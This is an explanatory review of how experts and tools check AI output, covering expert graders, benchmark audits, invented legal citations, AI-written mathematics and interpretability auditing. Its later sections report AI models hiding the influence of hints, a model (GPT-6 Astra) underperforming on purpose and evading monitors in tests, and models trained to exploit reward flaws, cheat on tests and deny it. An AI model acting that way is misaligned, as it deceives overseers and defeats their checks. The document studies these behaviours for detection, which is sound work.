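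Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the participants didn't know how often chatbots invent references, and that checking the references would have taken too long in a two-hour session. Participants always used the checklist second, so part of the improvement may be due to a second look. The checklist also tired them. The study doesn't give a catch rate because it counted how many experts noticed each kind of error, not how many errors they missed.

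An earlier phase of the project compared subject knowledge with knowledge of AI. Two scientists and a language-model specialist described the faults in 68 answers, using 49 labels. The scientists and the specialist shared 20 labels, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the specialist. One answer about testing an array of microphones left out the main test. The specialist noted that crucial information was missing, but a scientist knew which test was missing and that it had provided most of the lessons for improving the array.

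The scientists did not know one useful fact about chatbots, that they invent references. A person can learn this in a minute without knowing how a model computes its answers.

The participants' familiarity with the papers also makes this a favourable case. One participant asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, components that redirect light by diffraction. The system gave a largely accurate description of what these components do, and the participant saw at once that it didn't answer the question. Another participant worried that readers who didn't know a paper well wouldn't notice when an answer ignored a whole section of it.

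### Specialists grading answers about superconductors

Even physicists find papers about high-temperature superconductors difficult to assess. These materials conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures that are very cold but much higher than other superconductors need, and specialists still disagree about why. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) assembled a panel of twelve specialists for *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, and the panel wrote 67 questions about the field. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026.

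Six AI systems answered the questions in December 2024. Nine specialists each graded some of the answers from 0 to 2 for balance, completeness, brevity and evidence, without knowing which system had written them. Google's NotebookLM did best overall. It answered from 1,726 papers that the researchers had given it.

The specialists found errors that an outsider would probably miss. NotebookLM cited neutron scattering, a technique that fires neutrons at a material, as evidence about how electrons pair up in one superconductor. The specialists marked this as false because the technique doesn't measure that property. The same answer cited two papers about unrelated materials and repeated an early finding that later papers in the library had overturned. For another question, the panel had its own list of ten lines of evidence that a full answer should mention, which made omissions much easier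 to see. Even the best answers covered only a few of the ten.

Neither the preprint nor *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives a measure of how closely the graders agreed. The researchers compared the six systems only on questions where the same specialist had graded every system's answer, so a strict grader couldn't put one system at a disadvantage. But this doesn't show whether two specialists would grade the same answer alike.

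A study of an easier task gives a rough idea of how closely experts might agree. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, experts rated 80 summaries of biomedical papers, and the average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.76 out of a possible 1. Agreement may well be lower in a field with competing theories, where a specialist could mark an answer down for giving too much space to a theory she rejects.

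### Wrong answers that experts had approved

Experts also review benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. People write the questions and official answers, and other people check them before publication. Later audits of two well-known benchmarks found that many approved answers were wrong.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 questions by specialists in dozens of subjects. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using an AI program and independent specialists. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's developers later estimated an error rate of 18% from their own check. The gap between the estimates suggests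 that even careful reviewers may disagree about which answers are wrong.

The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The audit therefore measures how well quick approval works rather than what specialists can check when they have time.

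By keeping questions that leading AI models failed, the developers probably also increased the share of wrong official answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, so the question stays in. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong official answers. A model matches the official answer on 80% of the 950 sound questions and on none of the 50 faulty ones. The developers keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%.

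Mathematicians didn't do better with FrontierMath, a set of problems that take a researcher hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems for the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them and that people would examine the flagged problems. The earlier estimate was 7% to 10%, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*.

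The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Some of the corrected errors may have been less serious than the "fatal" ones in the first announcement.

A program can check in seconds whether a model's answer to a FrontierMath problem matches the official answer, but not whether the official answer is right. To verify that, a reviewer may have to solve the problem herself, which can take as long as it took the author. A reviewer with less time can judge only whether the problem and its solution look sensible.

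GPQA, an older benchmark of difficult science questions, used a stricter check. Its validators answered the questions before they saw the official answers. Rein and colleagues reported in 2023 that validators who had or were studying for a PhD in the subject agreed with the official answer only 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes that the validators recognised afterwards. Answering first can reveal disagreements that might never arise if a validator only read a plausible solution. A disagreement doesn't show who was wrong, but it identifies a question that needs another look.

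People wrote all these questions and answers, so the opacity of AI models can't explain the reviewers' failures. The reviewers needed more time, or an answer of their own to compare with the official one. Similar limits may explain some of the low catch rates for AI answers.

An audit also doesn't show how many errors it missed. Two groups can estimate this by searching separately. Suppose one group finds 100 faulty problems and the other finds 90, including 75 of the first group's 100. If their searches are independent, the second group has probably found about 75% of all the faults. Since it found 90, the total is about 120. Together the groups have found 115, so about five remain undiscovered. Both groups tend to find the obvious faults, so this method usually underestimates how many remain.

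### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers can check whether a cited case exists much faster than a mathematician can check a FrontierMath answer. They search for the case in a legal database, which takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of AI. If the case isn't there, something is wrong with the citation.

Even so, courts keep receiving filings with invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that relied on AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-software company Vaquill AI (2026). The total was about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

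In *Gregoire v. Board of Trustees of SF BART*, a case in Charlotin's database, a federal court in Northern California fined a lawyer $1,000 on 6 May 2026 over a fabricated case. The court also required the lawyer to take further legal training and send the order to the client and the bar. The database lists the use of AI as "implied", so the lawyer may not have admitted to it.

Lawyers still need to check answers from specialised legal software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before they answer. It also describes a new Florida court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

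Checking that a chatbot has described a case accurately takes longer than checking that the case exists. The lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for its name, but she has to read the relevant part of the judgment to find out whether a real case supports her claim. The dermatologists who judged CORA's citations faced the same problem.

The total of 2,184 doesn't measure how often lawyers fail to check. Some of the parties represented themselves and had no legal training. Charlotin also counts only decisions in which a court dealt with false content. His database doesn't cover the wider "universe of all fake citations", according to a note from it that beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* reproduces. It omits filings whose fake citations nobody noticed and filings in which a lawyer found and removed the fakes.

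The number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown. The 2,184 cases would be 0.2% of a million filings, or 11% of 20,000. The number of cases has tripled in less than ten months, but this could be because more people use chatbots, because judges and opposing lawyers have become more alert, or because Charlotin finds more of the decisions.

The cases do show that an easy, reliable check doesn't protect anyone who skips it. They also show the value of a second reader with a reason to look for mistakes. An opposing lawyer gains from exposing a false citation, much as the opposing model did in the debate experiments.

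### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written largely by an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 groups of related results, some on famous open problems. Many come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For these, a mathematician can focus on whether the formal statement expresses the claimed result. If the same share applies to the 372 groups, about 216 have no Lean proof, and someone has to check their arguments line by line.

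Formalising a mathematical result can take less time than finding it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took about 88 hours to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, announced in September, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. These figures are the company's own and cover a single problem.

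The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and hypotheses. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites the website Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI found the sign error in an internal audit. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. This disagreement affects what the case shows about how well independent mathematicians can check such work.

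The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. This isn't an error rate, because it covers only problems found by then and some of the revisions were minor. Mathematicians will probably refute some results long before they can confirm others, since a single wrong step can be enough to withdraw a proof, while confirming one requires checking every step.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not yet confirmed the claims about famous problems, and that confirmation can take months or years. An independent advisory group consulted by OpenAI did not endorse the findings. A later Infobae article describes withdrawals and corrections but no independent confirmation of any particular result. It quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects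 most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

Poor writing makes proofs slower to check, and a proof that nobody can follow is not a useful domain explanation, even if every step is correct. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at were better in how they cited other people's work.

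The Information Age article also reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the manuscripts, dismissed at least one major result as "a serious hallucination". That verdict is weak evidence against the proof unless it identifies a faulty step that a mathematician can check.

OpenAI hasn't named the model or published the prompts, but mathematicians don't need either to check a proof. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, out of roughly 4,000 it attempted. This would help people judge how good the model is at mathematics, though it wouldn't help them verify a particular proof.

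### Researchers who judged attempts at their own questions

Machine learning research often has no equivalent of a Lean proof. A paper can report its experiments accurately and still draw a conclusion they don't support. So in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked people who had already worked on a question to judge an AI system's attempt at it.

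The test used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data in a table differ from the data a model was given earlier. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task over many steps, had to investigate each paper's research question and write a paper good enough for the conference. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and additional computing power for each question. It could search the web, but the original findings weren't online. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

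Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments. But in the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the data model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, which he could recognise without knowing what happened inside Claude.

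Kirgis and colleagues also read the logs of the agents' actions and found that the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, often after small tests. This helped explain why the papers were poor, but the logs don't record the computation inside the model. The main flaws the reviewers objected to were visible in the papers themselves.

The two reviewers had spent months on the same questions, an advantage most reviewers lack. But they knew that an AI system had written the papers, they may have preferred their own approach, and both coauthored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged the risk of bias and published the reviews. They also repeated one project with a different agent program and a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That agent failed in similar ways, though this doesn't show that the reviewers were unbiased.

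Reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper also often disagree about whether to accept it. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good, especially if a developer submits many AI-written papers and reports only the ones that were accepted.

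The agents also had AI programs review their drafts. These reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts did, including the small number of signals in Nguyen's example. But they listed the serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human reviewers were better at identifying which flaws mattered most.

The agents' own review program never recommended acceptance. If the human reviewers were right, that was the correct verdict on both papers, but a program that rejected everything would have done equally well. The human reviews have the same limitation, because neither reviewer assessed a good AI-written paper in this study. To measure the reviewers' false-alarm rate, researchers would have to include papers of known quality and hide who or what wrote them.

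## Studies of what happens inside the model

The mathematicians and machine learning researchers who reviewed AI-written work found its errors by reading the proofs and papers one at a time, without seeing the computation that produced them. But a system can give many right answers for a reason that will fail in other cases, and someone who checks single answers may never notice. Researchers found this problem in medical prediction programs long before chatbots, and they have since built tools that show part of what a model computes.

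### Right answers for the wrong reason

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana and colleagues (2015) recount the episode in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The most accurate program was a neural network, whose calculations nobody could read. A less accurate program produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

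Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die described the records accurately. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would take away the care that had made the rule true. The neural network had learned from the same records, so the researchers suspected that it contained the same pattern, and perhaps others nobody had thought of, and decided not to use it on patients.

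A reviewer who compared the network's predictions with what happened to each patient would have found nothing wrong, because the patients with asthma had a low predicted risk and most of them survived. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction. A doctor might have objected to a low score for a patient with asthma, but the score was a single number that also depended on age, blood pressure and laboratory results, so she couldn't have seen what asthma contributed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model that was about as accurate as the complex ones. It showed the effect of asthma separately, and doctors could remove that effect from the model.

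Programs that read X-rays have learned a different kind of false clue, the hospital system an image came from. Zech and colleagues (2018) used images from several American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A program could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, partly because technicians place metal markers in the corner of the picture.

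A program can appear to detect pneumonia when it only recognises which hospital an image came from. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 images, with pneumonia in 340 from the first and 10 from the second. The program gives every image from the first hospital a high score and every image from the second a low one. In random pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, it would score the image with pneumonia higher 79% of the time, counting ties as half. On images from a third hospital, it would do no better than guessing.

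Testing on new data can therefore expose this fault without anyone examining the inside of the model. In three of the five comparisons that Zech and colleagues made, the programs did significantly worse on images from other hospitals. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar drop in programs that detected COVID-19. They used methods that highlight or alter parts of an image, and found that the programs relied on text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. They warned that tests at another hospital are not always enough, because the same shortcut may work there too. The asthma rule would have passed a test at any hospital that gave patients with asthma the same extra care.

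### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models are much harder to read than a list of rules. In Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company had released in October 2024. Their method has three steps:

1. They build a replacement model that imitates part of Claude's computation. It has 30 million features, which are units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as text about Texas.
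2. For a single prompt, they trace which features influenced each other and the output. They drop the weak connections and label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them.
3. They return to Claude itself, suppress or activate a group of features, and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

The third step is to run a test that the diagram could fail. When Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram shows features for Texas leading to "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

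Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two routes that work side by side. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and works like a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number that ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give 95.

When the researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Yet the diagram for this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process.

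Claude's explanation justifies its answer, even though Claude computed the answer a different way. Anyone who follows the steps in the explanation can verify that 36 + 59 is 95.

Knowing the mechanism is more useful for predicting errors on other sums. With the method Claude described, carrying mistakes can occur only in sums that require carrying. With the method it used, a poor estimate could produce a wrong answer even to 32 + 47, which requires no carrying. If the estimate were 73 instead of about 79, the closest number ending in 9 would be 69. This is an inference from the diagram, but a user could test it by giving the model a few thousand sums, using the diagram to choose which ones to try.

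In another example, the stated steps were both unfaithful and wrong. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it cannot do directly. When the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4, Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude's written calculation led to the new number. The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so a user with a calculator could catch the error. The diagram also shows where the 0.8 came from, which suggests that Claude may agree with other users' mistakes too.

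### A diagnosis traced through the model

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a few medical answers. In one prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache, pain under her right ribs and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude has to choose one more symptom to ask about, and it chooses visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active in the model, and the pregnancy and the blood pressure contributed most to this. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude's most likely question changed to one about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

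Claude had given suspected preeclampsia as its reason, so its stated reason appears to match part of the computation in this case. That could somewhat reassure a doctor, but she still wouldn't know whether the woman has preeclampsia. To find out, she needs the answer to the question and a urine test for protein.

The method worked less well in the case of a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles. Claude suggested asking about chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. The researchers couldn't tell from the diagram whether the model had compared the two conditions. They warn that such studies do not make it safe to trust a model's medical answers without human experts.

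### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

Tracing a single answer takes specialists hours, so most tests of faithfulness examine only behaviour. They usually involve reasoning models, which write out long working before the final answer. In the best-known test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the working acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), in which Young repeated the test with 12 models that anyone can download.

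Young asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that all pointed to the same wrong option. He counted a hint as having influenced the model if the model switched to that option, which happened in 10,276 runs, or 29% of those with a hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the working showed that the answer depended on the hint. For comparison, he also searched for key phrases and had a panel of three other models judge the unclear cases.

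| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
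| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The sixth hint, which put the wrong option first in the list, influenced too few answers for a separate comparison.

The two methods' results differ by 43 points for the professor's opinion. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on him. A model can mention his view, appear to weigh it against other evidence and follow it anyway. So a faithfulness percentage means little unless we know how the researchers defined faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test instead of 39%. Young thinks this is probably because his hints were more explicit, his criterion was broader and the model may have changed.

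Every hint pointed to a wrong option, so a domain expert who checked the answer itself could have rejected it even if the model's reasoning didn't mention the hint. The unfaithful reasoning matters more for deciding how to use the model. If a doctor includes a senior colleague's suspected diagnosis in her question, the chatbot's agreement is not an independent second opinion. She can avoid this by leaving out the colleague's view, which doesn't require knowing how the model works.

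Many users see only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that the models referred to the hint in their working about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to it 93% of the time in its working and never in its answers. These figures don't establish the systematic suppression that Young describes, because a final answer is much shorter than the working and leaves out most of it. But they show that someone who reads only the answer will seldom learn that a hint influenced it.

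*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers, using standard test questions rather than artificial planted hints. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives a different argument for each answer, at least one of the arguments probably did not determine the answer. Models that write out extended reasoning did better than others, but were still not entirely faithful. A reviewer can run this test by asking a question both ways.

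### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

Developers also use models' working to detect misbehaviour, usually by having a second program read it. For this purpose, the working only has to contain enough information to reveal what the model is doing wrong, even if it isn't completely faithful.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over what it writes in its working and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's technical report calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

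*Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces another passage of that report, in which OpenAI describes testing Astra under two conditions. The testers either did nothing to change the signals that reach the monitor or pushed the model to evade it. When pushed, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that its more worrying findings come largely from these adversarial tests. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, and it saw no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

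This result changes little for a pharmacist who recalculates a dose, because she never relied on the model's written reasoning to learn its intentions. It matters more to anyone who relies on tests. If a model can underperform on purpose without being detected, a low score on a test of dangerous skills is weaker evidence that the model lacks those skills. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning.

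### Auditors with and without access to internals

Researchers can test how much access to a model's internals helps by hiding something in the model and asking people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score answers during training. For example, the model had learned that these programs give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. The researchers also penalised the model for mentioning this aim. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model, and three found the aim. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

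Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with their tracing method. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. The model also tended to add a rhyme about the poem it had just written. When the researchers suppressed a group of such features, the probability of that rhyme fell from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that the hidden aim influenced the model's answers, but the researchers already knew the aim, which an auditor normally wouldn't.

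In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the search many times. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or agreeing with users who are wrong. They also trained each version not to admit the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

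Using only ordinary chat, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools worked without access to the model's internals. With one of them, a second model wrote varied openings of texts, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the internals did worse. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confession. One tool, which pushes the model's internal state towards honesty, reduced success across all the models to 22.3% because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

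Seeing the model's internals sometimes gave the agent an idea it had lacked. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. When it could also see the model's active features, several of which concerned regulation and criticism of government, it found the behaviour in eight. With two of the outside tools, however, it did so in 15 of 16 runs.

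The agent also often failed to use what the tools showed. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that fit only the test cases. The tool displayed features about competitive programming, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that evidence in a tool's output does not guarantee a successful audit. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable auditor might use the same evidence better.

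### When a model explains itself well or badly

An auditor who can learn everything from a model's own explanation doesn't need to examine its internals. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that many studies of internals ignore this, so a tool may get credit for finding something the auditor could have learned by asking the model. They therefore controlled how well the models explained themselves.

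In one study, researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used between one and four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to state the true rule, some gave no explanation, and the rest confidently stated a false rule based on other facts. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the model's decisions in new cases, with or without the output of one tool.

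When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any method that used the model's internals. When they were missing or false, the best of these methods, which estimate how strongly each fact in the input affects the decision, raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Several others gave no reliable benefit, including a form of the circuit tracing that Anthropic had applied to Claude.

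Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has already seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision in that case. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the information, measured in nats, that W gives about Y to an auditor who already has D, V and X. If the tool adds no information, the gain is zero. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats. The theorem concerns how well an auditor can predict the model, since Y is the model's decision and not necessarily the correct one. A tool could let her predict every decision without giving her any information about whether those decisions are right.

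The models in such experiments may not represent ordinary models well. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training the hidden rule into the Pando models had damaged their ability to hold a conversation. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. One of the tools that had failed in the original study tended to improve more on models that had regained more of their abilities. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the tools may work somewhat better on ordinary models than they did in the original study.

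Wang and colleagues also planted three medical biases in a language model. One version favoured diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then examined 163 such models. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three tools that used the models' internals helped it find the racial bias, but one made it worse at finding the age bias. Without these tools, the auditor did much better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the patient's sex, age or race.

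A hospital could look for biases like these without examining the model's internals. Wang and colleagues built pairs of questions that differed only in the patient's trait, and anyone can do the same by changing "Asian" to "white" in a case description and asking again. But a record contains many details, and it is hard to know which ones to change. Examining the internals is most useful if it suggests a detail that nobody had thought of.

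### What the methods miss

An explanation method can produce convincing pictures that have little to do with the model. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that draw heatmaps on images. They replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned. A heatmap that shows what the model learned should then change completely. Some methods passed this test, but the heatmaps from some popular ones hardly changed, because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image. A doctor looking at a single heatmap could not have told whether it came from a method that passed.

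Anthropic's tracing method has a better safeguard, because the researchers alter the model and check whether its output changes. But they got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even in those examples, the diagram doesn't show why the model attends to one part of the prompt and ignores another, so the researchers could not explain why Claude used the suggested answer at all in the cosine problem. They also had a clear guess about what they would find there, which makes a mechanism much easier to recognise.

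Neither tracing nor any of the auditing tools proves that an individual medical or legal answer is correct. That would require showing both that the model followed a sound procedure and that the facts it used are true. Better tools might show that the procedure was sound, but whether the facts are true depends on things outside the model. The pharmacist, even with proof that the model applied the clearance formula correctly, would still have to check the label and the woman's other medicines.

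Signals inside the model may help an expert decide what to check first. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of circuits that track whether a model has information about the person or thing in question. A program that reads such signals could flag a citation as probably invented. The warning would sometimes be wrong, so a lawyer would still have to look up the case.

### Where knowledge of the mechanism is worth most

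Looking inside the model adds little when an expert can check the answer quickly. It could help more with answers that nobody will check, by showing which new test cases would reveal that the model relies on a false clue.

A model's internals are also relevant to whether the reasons given for an answer are the ones that produced it, which matters more to a judge than to a pharmacist. An expert can't determine this by reading the text more carefully. In the radiology trial of step-by-step reasoning, even a perfect check of the steps would not have shown how GPT-4 reached its diagnoses.

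A hidden aim is even harder to find from the outside, because the model may behave well in every case an auditor thinks of. The argument about latent knowledge, in which a system reports what its checkers would believe, gives the same reason to look inside. So far, though, outside methods have found more of the behaviours researchers planted than inside methods have, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

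Subject knowledge remains necessary even when the tools work. The asthma rule predicted deaths correctly, and nothing in the pneumonia records showed that it was a mistake. Someone who knew how hospitals treat patients with asthma had to read the rule to recognize the problem.
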